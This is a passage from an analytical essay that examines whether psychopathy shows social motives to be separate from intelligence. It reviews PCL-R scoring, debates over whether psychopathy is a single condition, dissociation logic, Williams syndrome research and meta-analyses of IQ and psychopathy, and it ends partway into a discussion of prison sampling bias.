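# Sociopathy and whether social motivation is a separate part of human values

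## What psychopathy and sociopathy are, and the argument built on them

Psychopathy is a set of personality traits: callousness, shallow emotion, manipulation of others and impulsive antisocial conduct. Psychologists have studied it mostly in prisons, although the traits turn up in milder form everywhere. Sociopathy is an informal word for much the same thing. Both words call to mind someone who reasons as well as anybody but feels no guilt or sympathy and does not care what other people think of him. Some writers have built an argument about human values on that person:

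1. Some people lack certain social motives, that is, motives whose object is other people: their welfare, company, approval or submission.
2. The general intelligence of these people is intact.
3. If intelligence by itself produced those motives, people with intact intelligence would have them.
4. So intelligence does not produce the motives, and they form a separate part of what humans value.

Steven Byrnes, who has proposed that social drives are innate reward signals, gave a short version of the argument in an online discussion. He wrote that there is "huge variation" in the strength of social drives across neurotypical people, sociopaths and autistic people, and that "people in all three categories can be smart and competent". His opponent accepted that empathy and anger have some innate basis, but argued that status-seeking, guilt and revenge develop from a few simple drives through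 learning. They disagreed, then, about how much of human social feeling needs its own innate mechanisms.

Step 1 is a claim about real people, and it matters a good deal which people they are.

### The labels and where they came from

Physicians described people like this before the terms "psychopathy" and "sociopathy" existed. In 1786 the American physician Benjamin Rush described a man named Servin, who was a prodigy in science and art but had no appreciation of laws or moral norms. In France, Philippe Pinel wrote of insanity without delirium. The philosopher Sackris, in *The Disunity of Moral Judgment*, traces the idea from Rush and Pinel to the psychiatrist Hervey Cleckley, whose book *The Mask of Sanity* (1941) shaped the modern understanding of psychopathy. Cleckley wrote that one patient had a sharp intelligence but was as if colour-blind to goodness, evil, love and horror.

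Cleckley listed characteristics of his patients, including absence of remorse, inability to love, superficial charm and good "intelligence". Crime was not essential; in his view many criminals were not psychopaths and some psychopaths never broke the law. His cases are hard to use as support for step 2, because if good intelligence helps a patient qualify as a psychopath, those who qualify will tend to be intelligent anyway.

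Robert Hare, a Canadian psychologist, turned Cleckley's portrait into a rating scale for prisoners. He published preliminary work in 1980 and the Psychopathy Checklist-Revised, or PCL-R, in 1991. But in 1980 the American Psychiatric Association replaced psychopathy with antisocial personality disorder in the third edition of its diagnostic manual, the DSM, and defined the disorder by conduct: lying, stealing, truancy, erratic work, traffic arrests. Hare wrote in Psychiatric Times' *Psychopathy and Antisocial Personality Disorder* (1996) that the manual's editors thought clinicians would agree more easily about behaviour than about character. He thought easier agreement did not justify the change, because people with quite different personalities and motives now shared one diagnosis.

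Hare wrote that most psychopaths, apart from those who avoid the courts, meet the criteria for antisocial personality disorder, but that most people with the disorder are not psychopaths. *Related Psychological Disorders and Diagnoses*, from the information site Psychopathy Is, agrees that most people with the disorder are not psychopaths, but says that many people with psychopathy don't have the disorder. The number found without it presumably depends on how far researchers look beyond prisons. The current manual, DSM-5, includes a specifier for psychopathy in its alternative model of personality disorders, which *Antisocial Personality Disorder and Psychopathy* reviews, but not in the main diagnosis.

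Howard and Duggan (2022) note in *Antisocial Personality* that official classifications have used the adjectives antisocial, sociopathic and psychopathic, and that the World Health Organization prefers a fourth, "dissocial". Some authors still use "sociopathy" for people whose conduct they trace to abuse, neglect and violence in childhood, and "psychopathy" for a more heritable condition. Others use the words interchangeably. No current diagnostic manual includes sociopathy or "high-functioning sociopath", a phrase that Byrnes and many others have used for the clever, unfeeling person of step 1. The closest research is on so-called successful psychopaths, who have high levels of psychopathic traits and do well in life.

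Researchers use the term "callous-unemotional traits" for low guilt, low empathy and shallow emotion in children and adolescents. Gillespie, Jones and Garofalo, in *Psychopathy and dangerousness*, describe them as precursors of psychopathic traits that researchers can identify reliably and that stay fairly stable as people grow up. Both major diagnostic systems now let a clinician add the specifier "limited prosocial emotions" to a diagnosis of conduct disorder, the childhood pattern of aggression and rule-breaking. That specifier covers only the callous and emotional side of psychopathy, so it is closer to what step 1 needs than the adult diagnosis is.

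### How the PCL-R turns a person into a number

A trained rater interviews the person, reads their institutional files, and scores each of 20 items as 0 (absent), 1 (present to some degree) or 2 (clearly present), for a total between 0 and 40. Researchers usually count 30 or more as psychopathy, though *Aggressive Antisocial Behaviors Are Related to Character Maturity*, a study of young Swedish violent offenders, notes a proposal to use 25 in Europe. Raters often lack the information to score every item. In *Cortical Structure in Relation to Empathy and Psychopathy in 800 Incarcerated Men*, only 582 of 804 prisoners had a rating on every item, and the researchers estimated the other totals from the items that had been rated.

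Eighteen of the items fall into four facets, and the facets into two factors. The list below follows *Rational, emotional, or both?*, a study that used the German version.

| Factor | Facet | Items |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Interpersonal | superficial charm; grandiosity; pathological lying; manipulation and deceit |
| 1 | Affective | lack of remorse and guilt; shallow affect; lack of empathy; failure to accept responsibility |
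| 2 | Lifestyle | proneness to boredom; impulsivity; irresponsibility; parasitic lifestyle; lack of realistic long-term goals |
| 2 | Antisocial | poor behavioural control; early conduct problems; juvenile delinquency; revocation of conditional release; criminal versatility |

The two items left over concern promiscuity and a string of short marriages.

Guilt and sympathy, the motives that matter most in step 1, belong to the affective facet, which supplies at most 8 of the 40 points. No item directly rates indifference to other people's good opinion. The antisocial facet counts crimes, so critics object that a psychologist who explains a man's offences by his psychopathy may be explaining them by a score that already includes them. *Validation of the Psychopathic Processing and Personality Assessment in the Czech Republic* repeats this objection.

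The full rating takes hours and needs files that exist mainly for prisoners and patients, so studies of students and the general public rely on self-report questionnaires. These are based on different definitions of psychopathy. Levenson's scale is meant to separate primary from secondary psychopathy, Hare's self-report scale uses the same four facets as the full rating, and the Triarchic Psychopathy Measure scores boldness, meanness and disinhibition. The review *Comparing the relationship between emotional responsiveness and psychopathy across assessment types* reports correlations from 0.19 to 0.79 between total scores on different questionnaires.

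Agreement with the clinicians' ratings is worse, especially for the Factor 1 traits, which matter most here. Some of the work in that review suggests that questionnaire measures of these traits share less than 3 per cent of their variance with clinical measures. In practice, a person's answers about his own coldness barely predict how cold a trained rater will find him. Lying may explain some of this and poor self-knowledge more, or the two methods may measure different things. Either way, a finding about students who describe themselves as callous does not carry over to prisoners with high PCL-R scores without further evidence.

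### How common high scores are

In 1996 Hare put the average score at about 22 for offenders and 5 for people who are not criminals, with 15 to 20 per cent of offenders scoring 30 or above. Such scores are rare outside prison. Sanz-García and colleagues' *Prevalence of Psychopathy in the General Adult Population* (2021) pooled 16 samples with 11,497 adults and estimated a psychopathy rate of 4.5 per cent. The rate was 1.2 per cent (margin of error 0 to 3.7) in studies that used the PCL-R or its shorter versions, and 5.4 per cent in studies that used other instruments. Rates in individual samples ranged from 0 to 21 per cent.

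Differences in who was sampled may explain part of the split between instruments. Average prevalence was 1.9 per cent in community samples, 8.1 per cent among university students and 12.9 per cent among employees of certain organisations, though the last figure rests on only 668 people. When Sanz-García and colleagues controlled for the type of sample, the effect of the instrument fell just short of statistical significance. Prevalence was 7.9 per cent among men and 2.9 per cent among women.

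All these percentages depend on where the cutoff score is set. Most of the evidence that Gillespie and colleagues and the prevalence review cite favours a continuum, on which a man who scores 31 differs from a man who scores 28 only in degree. On that view, "lack" in step 1 is usually too strong a word. People with high scores have less of something than others, and how much less has to be measured.

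### Primary and secondary psychopathy

High scorers also differ from one another. In 1941 the psychiatrist Benjamin Karpman distinguished primary psychopaths, who are callous and free of anxiety, from secondary psychopaths, who behave similarly because of emotional disturbance. He thought the secondary type was treatable. Researchers today often separate the two groups by anxiety, which is low in primary psychopaths and high in secondary ones. Secondary psychopaths tend to lash out when provoked, while primary psychopaths lean more towards planned exploitation. In several studies the secondary group was more violent.

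This distinction matters for the argument about values because only the primary psychopath looks like a person with a motive missing. An anxious, hostile man may hurt people because fear and anger overwhelm his concern for others. Most subtype studies have found that offenders of both types score high on both factors, according to *Comparing the relationship between emotional responsiveness and psychopathy across assessment types*, although writers sometimes treat Factor 1 as identifying the first type and Factor 2 the second. Specialists also disagree about how many subtypes there are. *Psychopathy Subgroups*, a study of prison inmates, notes that researchers generally agree that people with psychopathic traits are a mixed group but agree little on how to divide them.

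### One score, two different people

A simple calculation shows how mixed the group can be. Suppose a rater gives Adam a 2 on every Factor 1 item and the two items that belong to neither factor, and a 1 on everything else. Ben gets a 1 on the items where Adam scored 2, and a 2 on the rest.

| Facet (highest possible score) | Adam | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Interpersonal (8) | 8 | 4 |
| Affective (8) | 8 | 4 |
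| Lifestyle (10) | 5 | 10 |
| Antisocial (10) | 5 | 10 |
| Leftover items (4) | 4 | 2 |
| Total (40) | 30 | 30 |

Adam is a smooth, remorseless liar with a somewhat disorderly life. Ben is impulsive and somewhat cold, and has a long criminal record. Both pass the usual cut-off, but they don't both score 2 on any item. Neither has a 0, so they share every trait to at least some degree. If the rater used only 0s and 2s, any two people with a total of 30 would share at least ten clearly present traits. Real profiles are less neatly divided than these, because the facets tend to rise and fall together, but more than 8.5 million combinations of ratings add up to exactly 30.

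A third case is a stronger objection to step 1. Carl scores 0 on all four affective items because he feels remorse, has deep emotions, empathises and accepts responsibility. He can still score 32 on the other 16 items. Such a man may be rare or may not exist, but the scoring allows for him, so a study that reports only total scores cannot show that its psychopaths lack guilt or empathy.

### Is there one condition at all?

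Rasmus Rosenberg Larsen, a philosopher of science at the University of Toronto who wrote *Psychopathy Unmasked* (2025), told the podcast Big Brains that psychopathy is a "zombie idea", one that persists despite being discredited. He thinks clinicians who use the PCL-R select people without measuring anything they have in common. He suggests rereading Cleckley's 15 case histories, where he finds war veterans with trauma, addicts, and women faulted for being lesbian or divorced in mid-century Georgia. He compares the diagnosis to multiple personality disorder, which Cleckley also helped to make famous.

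Larsen's evidence from brain scans is more exact. *The Neuroscience of Psychopathy Has a Spin Problem*, an excerpt from the book, describes a count he made with Jarkko Jalava, Stephanie Griffiths and Emma Alcott. They found 38 studies of brain structure and PCL-R psychopathy, which reported 791 effects, 64 per cent of them null. In 45 review articles from the same period, an average of only 9 per cent of the reported effects were null. The gap discredits the reviews but is less decisive about psychopathy, because 36 per cent of the effects in the studies were not null. Chance would give about 5 per cent if every test were independent and honestly reported. Larsen attributes the non-null effects to drug use, medication and head injury, and notes that they often point in opposite directions. Grouping several conditions under a single score would also produce such conflicting results, so the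 scans are clearer evidence against one uniform disorder than against any disorder at all.

In *Philosophers on Psychopaths* (2017), Jalava and Griffiths similarly argue that several philosophers, perhaps following the lead of social scientists, misread or simplified the data to support conclusions about psychopaths' moral responsibility. It is easy to make the same mistake in the argument about values, which needs an example of a mind that is normal except that it lacks sympathy, by treating a group average as evidence of such a mind.

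Defenders of the concept have two kinds of evidence. One is statistical. *Validating a Four-Factor Model of Psychopathic Personality from the Triarchic Psychopathy Measure* (2025) treats psychopathy as one broad dimension made up of four correlated factors, and reports that this structure holds up across different tests and populations. The other is predictive. Gillespie and colleagues combined earlier meta-analyses covering about 77,000 people and found a correlation of 0.284 between psychopathy and violence, aggression or reoffending. But Larsen told Big Brains that the difference in reoffending between high and low scorers is too small to see with the naked eye. A correlation of that size explains about 8 per cent of the variation, so it can matter to a parole board dealing with thousands of cases and still be hard to notice in a small group of former prisoners.

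Neither the correlations between traits nor the traits' ability to predict violence establishes that they form a single condition. Traits can correlate because one causes another, or because a bad childhood contributes to several of them. A sum of unrelated risk factors can predict violence quite well, just as smoking, age and blood pressure together predict heart attacks. So far, those who doubt that the traits form a single condition have the better case.

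The argument about values can survive this, because it requires only a motive that varies while intelligence does not, and psychopathy need not be a single thing for that. A researcher can set aside the total score and ask whether people who feel little guilt, respond weakly to others' distress, or have little wish for approval reason any worse than other people. The factors already differ in how they correlate with traumatic and adverse experiences, with correlations ranging from slightly negative to 0.27 in the four-factor study's summary of earlier work. Studying one trait at a time also resolves Carl's case, since his score on guilt would place him with everyone else.

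Arguing from specific traits instead of the psychopathy label still leaves two problems. Larsen contends that studies of empathy and moral judgment find no difference between high and low scorers. If he is right about a given trait, changing the label will not show that high scorers lack the motive. The argument also depends on the Factor 1 traits, on which questionnaires and trained raters agree least. A study of guilt or empathy on its own therefore has to show first that it has measured that trait, preferably without relying on self-report.

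## How a missing motive could show that motives are separate

Suppose a study does measure sympathy well, and finds people who feel very little of it but reason as well as anyone. It would be natural to conclude that sympathy is separate from intelligence. But "separate" has several meanings, and the finding might support one of them while leaving the others open. A motive could be separable from intelligence in four senses:

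- It varies independently between people. Knowing how intelligent someone is gives no clue to how sympathetic he is. To show this, researchers need good measures of both in a broad sample of people, and a correlation near zero.
- It has its own brain circuit. Some part of the brain does the work of sympathy and little else. The best evidence would be brain damage that reduces sympathy and spares reasoning, together with damage somewhere else that does the reverse.
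- It develops from its own causes. Some genes or experiences make people more or less sympathetic without making them more or less intelligent. Showing this takes genetic studies, or studies that follow children from infancy.
- It works without the rest. Sympathy still moves a person to help others when his reasoning is poor. Researchers would have to observe the motive at work in people with severe intellectual disability.

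A motive can be separable in one of these senses and not in another. The heart and the kidneys are different organs, but the kidneys soon fail if the heart stops. Two traits can also vary independently even if one depends on the other. For example, sympathy may require only the modest intelligence needed to understand that someone else is in pain. If everyone in a study has that much, differences above that level might not affect sympathy.

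Even separate brain circuits can come from nearly identical beginnings. *Development itself is the key to understanding developmental disorders* (Karmiloff-Smith, 1998) describes a computer model of vision by O'Reilly and McClelland in which two channels received the same input and differed only in how quickly their activity changed. As the network learned, the fast channel came to represent where objects were and the slow channel what they were. Someone who examined only the finished network might think that a designer had planned two systems.

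The argument about values concludes that intelligence does not cause social motives. Comparisons of adults with high and low psychopathy scores mostly bear on whether intelligence and social motives vary independently, so something more is needed to support the causal conclusion.

### Single and double dissociations

Neuropsychologists have long used missing abilities to work out how the mind is organised, by looking for dissociations, cases in which a person does badly on one task and normally on another. The philosopher Martin Davies describes a pair of cases in *Double Dissociation* (2010). In the first, a patient known as HM could not commit new events to long-term memory after surgeons removed parts of both temporal lobes. He could still repeat six digits forwards and five backwards, so his short-term memory was intact. This fit the theory of the time, which held that information had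 to pass through short-term memory to reach long-term memory. On that theory, HM had lost something that only the later stage required.

Then Elizabeth Warrington came across KF, a man with a severe head injury. He could recall only the first of two digits, but he learned new word pairs normally. When she described this to Tim Shallice, who later studied KF with her, he said it was theoretically impossible. HM and KF form a double dissociation, and their cases persuaded many researchers that information can enter long-term memory without passing through the short-term store.

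A single dissociation is weaker evidence. *Double Dissociations Emerge in a Flat Attractor Network* (Malharin, Mancini and Magnuson, 2024) gives the example of a person with a damaged knee who can walk normally but not run. Walking and running use the same knee, but running puts more strain on it.

The clever person without sympathy is a single dissociation, which is almost enough for step 3 of the argument. If his intelligence were fully normal, he would show that intelligence isn't sufficient for sympathy. But he might have a slight weakness in some general ability that an IQ test doesn't detect. If sympathy requires more of that ability than the test does, the weakness would show up in sympathy first. A person with low intelligence and plenty of sympathy would count against that explanation. He would also show that sympathy doesn't need much intelligence, which the first case can't show.

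Even two opposite cases can mislead. Here are some invented scores for two patients:

| Patient | Task 1 | Task 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Mild damage | 95 | 70 |
| Severe damage | 20 | 40 |

One patient does better on Task 1 than on Task 2, and the other does the reverse. But damage to a single system could produce these scores if performance on Task 1 holds up under mild damage and collapses under worse damage, while performance on Task 2 declines steadily. Davies explains that Shallice's remedy is to compare the patients with each other and require each to do better than the other on one task. The single-system case fails this test because the patient with milder damage does better on both tasks. For the argument about values to work, the unsympathetic person must reason better than the intellectually disabled person but score lower on the same test of sympathy.

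Davies lists three assumptions behind this kind of research: the mind consists of somewhat independent components, damage can remove or impair components but does not add new ones or reorganise the rest, and all healthy people have the same components. Alfonso Caramazza argued that even if these assumptions hold, researchers may average patients' scores only if the patients all have the same damage. Two people who pass the PCL-R cut-off can differ as much as Adam and Ben did, so the average score of a group of psychopaths may not describe any of its members.

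According to Davies, a double dissociation can support the explanation that two components are separate, but it never proves it. As with evidence elsewhere in science, the strength of that support depends on how much worse the alternative explanations are.

### Opposite deficits without separate modules

One alternative comes from artificial neural networks. *Double Dissociation Without Modularity* (Plaut, 1995) studied a network that pronounced written words by way of their meanings and had no separable components. Concrete words such as "cat" had more features of meaning than abstract words such as "loss". According to *Commentary on Thomas*, a contribution to a debate about developmental disorders, the network therefore relied more on its recurrent connections, which feed activity back through the network, for concrete words, and less on the forward connections from spelling to meaning.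 Damage to the forward connections impaired the pronunciation of abstract words more, and damage to the recurrent connections impaired that of concrete words more. A neuropsychologist who saw only the errors might infer one module for concrete words and another for abstract words, though the network had neither.

Malharin and colleagues repeated the experiment with a simpler network and 80 words. They trained ten versions, made ten copies of each to simulate 100 patients, and removed between 10 and 80 per cent of one kind of connection. When they damaged the connections from spelling to meaning, most of the simulated patients did worse on abstract words, but at every level of damage some did worse on concrete words. Damage to the recurrent connections almost always hurt concrete words more. The network had developed a partial division of labour without being designed to. It is less impressive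 that damage to a single set of connections could produce opposite deficits, because the researchers counted differences of any size, and a few of 100 randomly damaged networks will go against the trend by chance.

Bullinaria, in *Connectionist Neuropsychology* (2005), raises a similar objection. He argues that networks in which every unit contributes to every task generally produce only single dissociations, once researchers exclude chance effects in very small networks and differences in how often each word occurs in training. When he let word frequency vary, he got a strong double dissociation between common irregular words and rare regular ones. He thinks his disagreement with Plaut is mostly about terminology, which seems right. In Plaut's network, concrete and abstract words relied on different connections to different degrees, so the opposite deficits reflected a real difference inside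 the network, though not a division into two parts.

Sympathy and reasoning could be related in the same way. Both presumably draw on attention, memory and learning from experience. If they do so in different proportions, that alone might leave some people weak in sympathy and others weak in reasoning. A network that reads 80 words can't establish that human motives work like this, but it shows that opposite deficits are not enough to rule it out.

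### Why a developmental condition is different

HM and KF had ordinary adult minds before their brain damage, but most people with psychopathy never did, since callous-unemotional traits usually appear in childhood. Karmiloff-Smith warned against treating a developmental condition as a normal mind with one part missing. A small early difference affects what a child attends to and learns, which affects later learning, so by adulthood much of the mind may have developed differently, including abilities that look normal.

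One of her examples is a Costa Rican family in which half the members studied, over eight generations, began to lose their hearing at about age ten and were completely deaf by thirty. Geneticists traced the deafness to a single mutation. The affected gene helps to control the assembly of fibres that keep cells rigid throughout the body. The hair cells of the ear are especially sensitive to a slight loss of rigidity, so a general fault produced a specific disability. Lack of sympathy could likewise be the most visible result of some broader difference in how a child's brain develops.

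Karmiloff-Smith also questioned what a normal test score shows. People with Williams syndrome, a rare genetic condition, matched ordinary people on tests of recognising faces, but they mostly compared faces feature by feature, while ordinary people mostly took in each face as a whole. So a normal IQ score doesn't establish that a psychopath reasons in the normal way. This objection is weaker for adults who lose their sympathy after a brain injury, because their minds had developed before the injury.

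### Williams syndrome as the reverse case

Williams syndrome is also the best-known candidate for the reverse of psychopathy. It affects about one person in 7,500 and occurs when one copy of chromosome 7 is missing a stretch of 26 to 28 genes. *Modeling Williams syndrome from a neurodevelopmental perspective* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes unusually strong sociability as one of the syndrome's most distinctive features and puts the average IQ between 50 and 60, with a range from 40 to 100.

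The evidence for sociability in Williams syndrome is good. *Social Phenotypes of Autism Spectrum Disorders and Williams Syndrome* (Asada and Itakura, 2012) reviews an experiment in which pre-school children with Williams syndrome were more willing to approach strangers than other children of the same age. They were also more willing than children of the same mental age, so they weren't simply behaving like younger children. Some started an interaction before the stranger had noticed them, which none of the typically developing children did.

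Evidence of concern for others is more mixed. *The role of social motivation in sharing and fairness* (Foti, Costanzo and colleagues, 2024) cites an earlier experiment in which an adult pretended to have hurt her knee. Children with Williams syndrome comforted her more than children with Down syndrome or typically developing children did. But they helped less than typically developing children when she asked for help folding up a toy tunnel, a task that took more thought and coordination.

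Foti and colleagues gave six candies each to 17 people with Williams syndrome and 20 typically developing six-year-olds. The people with Williams syndrome had an average age of 22, an average IQ of 48 and an average mental age of about six. Each participant could keep the candies or give some to an absent child. At first the two groups gave about the same amount. They then watched an adult give away either five of her six candies or only one. After either demonstration, the people with Williams syndrome gave more than before, and the six-year-olds gave less. Foti and colleagues conclude that social motivation is sufficient for generous sharing. That is doubtful, because the people with Williams syndrome gave more even after watching an adult keep nearly everything. They may have taken any gift as a hint of what adults wanted from them, and a wish to please the adult differs from concern for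 the absent child.

In a second game, participants could reject a division of candies, in which case nobody got any. The researchers expected people with Williams syndrome to accept one candy while a puppet got four, out of kindness. Instead they rejected such offers more often than equal ones, as the six-year-olds did, and tended to accept offers that favoured themselves. The two groups had 14 and 17 people, so the study could have missed a moderate difference. Still, it found that people who were far more outgoing than average were about as generous without prompting as others of their mental age.

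Mental age also limits what the syndrome can show about intelligence. Karmiloff-Smith argued that a fluent speaker with an IQ of 51 doesn't prove that grammar develops without intelligence, because his mental age is seven and most children have acquired most of their language by five. Similarly, ordinary six-year-olds comfort people and share. An adult with a mental age of six who does so shows that sympathy doesn't rise in step with intelligence, but not that sympathy could exist without any intelligence.

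Researchers also disagree about whether the sociability of people with Williams syndrome comes from a stronger social motive. *Preserved search asymmetry in the detection of fearful faces among neutral faces* describes two rival accounts, one based on the amygdala, a region involved in emotion, and the other on the frontal lobes. On the frontal account, people with the syndrome want to approach strangers and can't hold themselves back. *A Role for Transcription Factor GTF2IRD2 in Executive Function in Williams-Beuren Syndrome* also suggests that poor impulse control may underlie the friendliness. If so, part of what looks like a stronger social motive is weak self-control, which is closely related to general intellectual ability.

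Sociability is also different from social skill. In *Autistic Traits, Pragmatic Difficulties, and Adaptive Outcomes in Williams Syndrome*, Katsarou and Kyvrakidou (2026) found consistent reports of trouble with conversation and give-and-take in people with the syndrome, some of whom also had autistic traits. In one small study in Asada and Itakura's review, half of the children with Williams syndrome scored somewhere in the autistic range on a standard autism assessment.

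The genetics give some support to the idea that sociability develops from its own causes. *Unaltered empathy-related behaviors in Williams–Beuren syndrome mouse models* (Cha and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work on mice that lacked one half or the other of the relevant stretch of genes. Mice without the half containing the gene *Gtf2i* were more sociable, while mice without the other half mainly had cognitive problems. *Consistent hypersocial behavior in mice carrying a deletion of Gtf2i* reports that losing one copy of that gene is enough to make mice more sociable. In people, *Mapping Genetically Controlled Neural Circuits of Social Behavior and Visuo-Motor Integration* compared eight patients with rare deletions and also found signs that different genes affect friendliness and thinking. But it linked *GTF2I* and a neighbouring gene to spatial and motor skill, and linked willingness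 to approach people to genes mostly in the other half. The studies agree that sociability and cognition can be affected separately, but they nearly reverse which genes affect each, so the human result in particular needs a larger sample.

So and colleagues then tested something closer to sympathy. Their mice watched another mouse receive electric shocks, and later met a partner that had also been shocked. Mice with either half of the deletion froze in fear about as much as normal mice while watching, and groomed the distressed partner about as much. The groups were small, and no mouse had the whole deletion. If the results carry over to people, though, Williams syndrome increases the liking for company but leaves sympathy roughly unchanged. It would then be poor evidence of a double dissociation with psychopathy, because a double dissociation requires the same motive to be low in one condition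 and normal or high in the other.

### Telling one missing motive from another

The argument also needs a way to tell which motive a person lacks. Harming someone for gain doesn't show which one, because several different deficits would lead to the same act. A simple model, invented for this report along with its numbers, illustrates the problem.

Imagine a man deciding whether to cheat a neighbour. The value of cheating, to him, is

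V = s + a·w·o + δ·p

Here s is his own gain, and o is the neighbour's loss, written as a negative number. The variable a is how much attention he gives the neighbour, from 0 to 1, and w is the weight he puts on other people's interests. The variable p is a later penalty, also negative, and δ is the weight he puts on his own future. He cheats if V is above zero.

Let s = 10, o = −20 and p = −12. An ordinary man has a = 1, w = 0.3 and δ = 0.5. The neighbour's loss and the penalty then each count for −6, so V = 10 − 6 − 6 = −2, and he refrains. The table shows what happens when one of his three traits changes, and then what happens under two tests. One test draws his full attention to the neighbour, which sets a to 1, and the other doubles the penalty to −24.

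| Person | V at first | V with attention drawn to the victim | V with the penalty doubled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | −2 | −2 | −8 |
| No weight on others (w = 0) | +4 | +4 | −2 |
| Little attention to others (a = 0.2) | +2.8 | −2 | −3.2 |
| Little weight on his future (δ = 0.1) | +2.8 | +2.8 | +1.6 |

All three altered men cheat at first. Pointing out the victim stops only the inattentive man, who cared about his neighbour but hadn't been thinking about him. Doubling the penalty stops the inattentive man and the man with no concern for others, but not the man who gives little thought to his future. Psychologists have proposed versions of all three deficits as explanations of psychopathy, but only the man with no concern for others (w = 0) lacks the motive that the argument is about.

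Without the attention test, nobody could separate a from w by watching what people do, because the two always appear multiplied together. A man with full attention and a w of 0.06 would make the same choices as the inattentive man in the table. With these numbers, a man cheats whenever w is below 0.2, so his conduct could make a modest reduction in concern look like a complete absence of it.

In the penalty test, a penalty greater than 40 would stop even the man with δ = 0.1, so an experimenter should try several sizes and see how quickly behaviour changes. The model also treats the three traits as separate quantities. Real people might have a low w because they have spent their lives paying little attention to others. Drawing their attention to a victim once would then have no effect, and the test would misclassify them.

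Intelligence does not appear in the formula, but it affects the estimates used in it. A man who cares normally about his future, but wrongly thinks the penalty is only a sixth of its real size, gets V = 10 − 6 − 1 = +3 and cheats. If the penalty doubles and he makes the same error, he still cheats, at V = +2. In both tests he behaves like the man who gives little weight to his future, though the cause is a false belief. To tell them apart, an experimenter would have to ask each man what he expects to happen.

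## Whether intelligence is intact in psychopathy

Step 2 of the argument about values is that people who lack certain social motives have intact general intelligence. Cleckley went further and called the psychopath "usually more clever than the average person" (quoted in *Psychopathy, intelligence and emotional responding in a non-forensic sample*). Psychologists have since compared IQ scores with psychopathy scores in more than a hundred samples and found almost no relationship on average. The results are less clear for guilt and sympathy taken separately, and for abilities that IQ tests don't measure.

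### IQ and psychopathic traits

Sánchez de Ribera, Kavish and colleagues (2019), in *Untangling intelligence, psychopathy, antisocial personality disorder, & conduct problems*, combined 94 studies with 46,784 people. Total psychopathy scores correlated with IQ at −0.07, and antisocial personality disorder at −0.13. Both figures are the same in the final draft and the published version, but the correlation for conduct disorder changed from −0.11 in the draft to −0.13 in the published version.

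The table gives their results for psychopathy and its four facets. Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation in IQ that goes along with the trait. The last column multiplies the correlation by 2 and by 15, the standard deviation of IQ, to predict the IQ of someone two standard deviations above the mean on that trait.

| Score | Correlation with IQ | Share of variation | Predicted IQ |
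|---|---|---|---|
| Total psychopathy | −0.07 | 0.5% | 97.9 |
| Interpersonal facet | +0.14 | 2.0% | 104.2 |
| Affective facet | −0.16 | 2.6% | 95.2 |
| Lifestyle facet | −0.05 | 0.3% | 98.5 |
| Antisocial facet | −0.12 | 1.4% | 96.4 |

A person with a very high total psychopathy score should have an IQ about two points below average, which is less than many people's scores change when they retake the test. The lifestyle and antisocial results were not statistically significant.

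Guilt and sympathy belong to the affective facet, where the correlation is larger. People who feel less of either tend to score slightly lower on IQ tests, both verbal (−0.18) and non-verbal (−0.12). The positive result for the interpersonal facet is less certain, because it barely reached significance and the same traits had correlations near zero with verbal and non-verbal intelligence when researchers measured the two separately. Kavish, Bergstrøm and colleagues (2020) point out in *Examining the association between childhood cognitive ability and psychopathic traits* that each facet result also rested on only 6 to 12 correlations.

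Kavish and colleagues had better evidence about timing. They studied 292 men from a working-class part of London who had taken intelligence tests at age 8. Interviewers rated the men for psychopathic traits at 48. Those with lower childhood scores had somewhat higher ratings on the affective, lifestyle and antisocial facets, but not the interpersonal one. In an earlier draft of the meta-analysis, Sanchez de Ribera, Kavish and Boutwell (2018) had suggested that truancy, suspension and prison might lower psychopathic people's IQ scores by reducing their schooling. Lost schooling can't explain much of a difference already present at 8. A common cause, or some small effect of intelligence on callousness, fits the London results better.

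Michels (2022), in *General Intelligence and the Dark Triad*, reviewed 143 studies of psychopathy, narcissism and Machiavellianism, a manipulative and cynical outlook. He found no meaningful link between any of the three and intelligence. The overall correlation for psychopathy was −0.075, with a small negative correlation for Factor 2. The two reviews drew on many of the same studies, so the close match with the 2019 figure is weaker support than a match between independent reviews would be.

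Michels also obtained the original scores of 966 people from seven studies. Most of these studies had correlations of about −0.1, but the correlation across all the scores combined was −0.32. He suggests that each study covered too narrow a range of people to show the full relationship. Pooling could also have created the stronger correlation. If the samples with the highest average psychopathy had the lowest average IQ, the combined scores would show a strong link even if there were none within any sample. Michels trusts the larger meta-analysis more, which seems reasonable.

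The correlation between psychopathy and intelligence may also differ by sex. In the review by Sánchez de Ribera and colleagues, it was −0.19 in samples of women and a non-significant −0.03 in samples of men. The claim that intelligence is intact therefore has better support for men, who make up most of the clever, unfeeling people in this literature.

### What a near-zero correlation shows about one person

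If IQ and psychopathy scores both follow bell curves, a correlation of −0.07 means that about 13 per cent of people two standard deviations above the mean in psychopathy have an IQ over 115, compared with 16 per cent of people overall. High IQs are therefore nearly as common among people with high psychopathy scores as in the general population.

A correlation near zero can miss a curved relationship, such as intelligence being low at both extremes of psychopathy and high in the middle. Michels tested for such curves in his pooled scores, and they explained less than an extra one per cent of the variation in IQ. Intelligence and total psychopathy therefore seem to vary almost independently between people, which is the weakest of the four senses of "separable".

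A normal average IQ among psychopaths wouldn't show that any particular psychopath is unimpaired. Suppose that whatever made people callous also took 10 IQ points from half of them, while the other half started 10 points above average and lost nothing. The group's average would be exactly normal. Nobody can tell from a man's IQ of 110 whether he would have scored 120 if he had developed differently. The results of the studies in the 2019 review also varied far more than chance would produce, so the average of −0.07 probably combines groups in which the relationship differs.

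Low intelligence explains very little of the lack of sympathy. The affective facet correlates with IQ at only −0.16. Measurement error weakens observed correlations, but even if the affective ratings had a reliability of only 0.7 and the IQ tests one of 0.9, the corrected correlation would be about −0.20. IQ would then account for about 4 per cent of the variation in the affective facet, and almost all of the difference between warm and cold people would have to come from something else.

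These results provide little evidence about people with very low intelligence, whom researchers often exclude. For example, *Fluid intelligence moderates the link between psychopathy and aggression* (Thomson, Kevorkian and colleagues, 2022) required participants to have an estimated IQ above 75. So sympathy could still require a modest level of intelligence.

### Who ends up in a prison study

Much of the evidence comes from men in prison. Psychopathy and intelligence both affect who gets caught, so prisons are an odd place to look for a link between them. The invented numbers below describe a population in which the two are unrelated, with half the psychopathic men and half the others in the more intelligent half.

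| Group | Number of men | Risk of prison | Prisoners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychopathic, cleverer | 100 | 20% | 20 |
| Psychopathic, less clever | 100 | 40% | 40 |
| Other, cleverer | 10,000 | 1% | 100 |
| Other, less clever | 10,000 | 4% | 400 |

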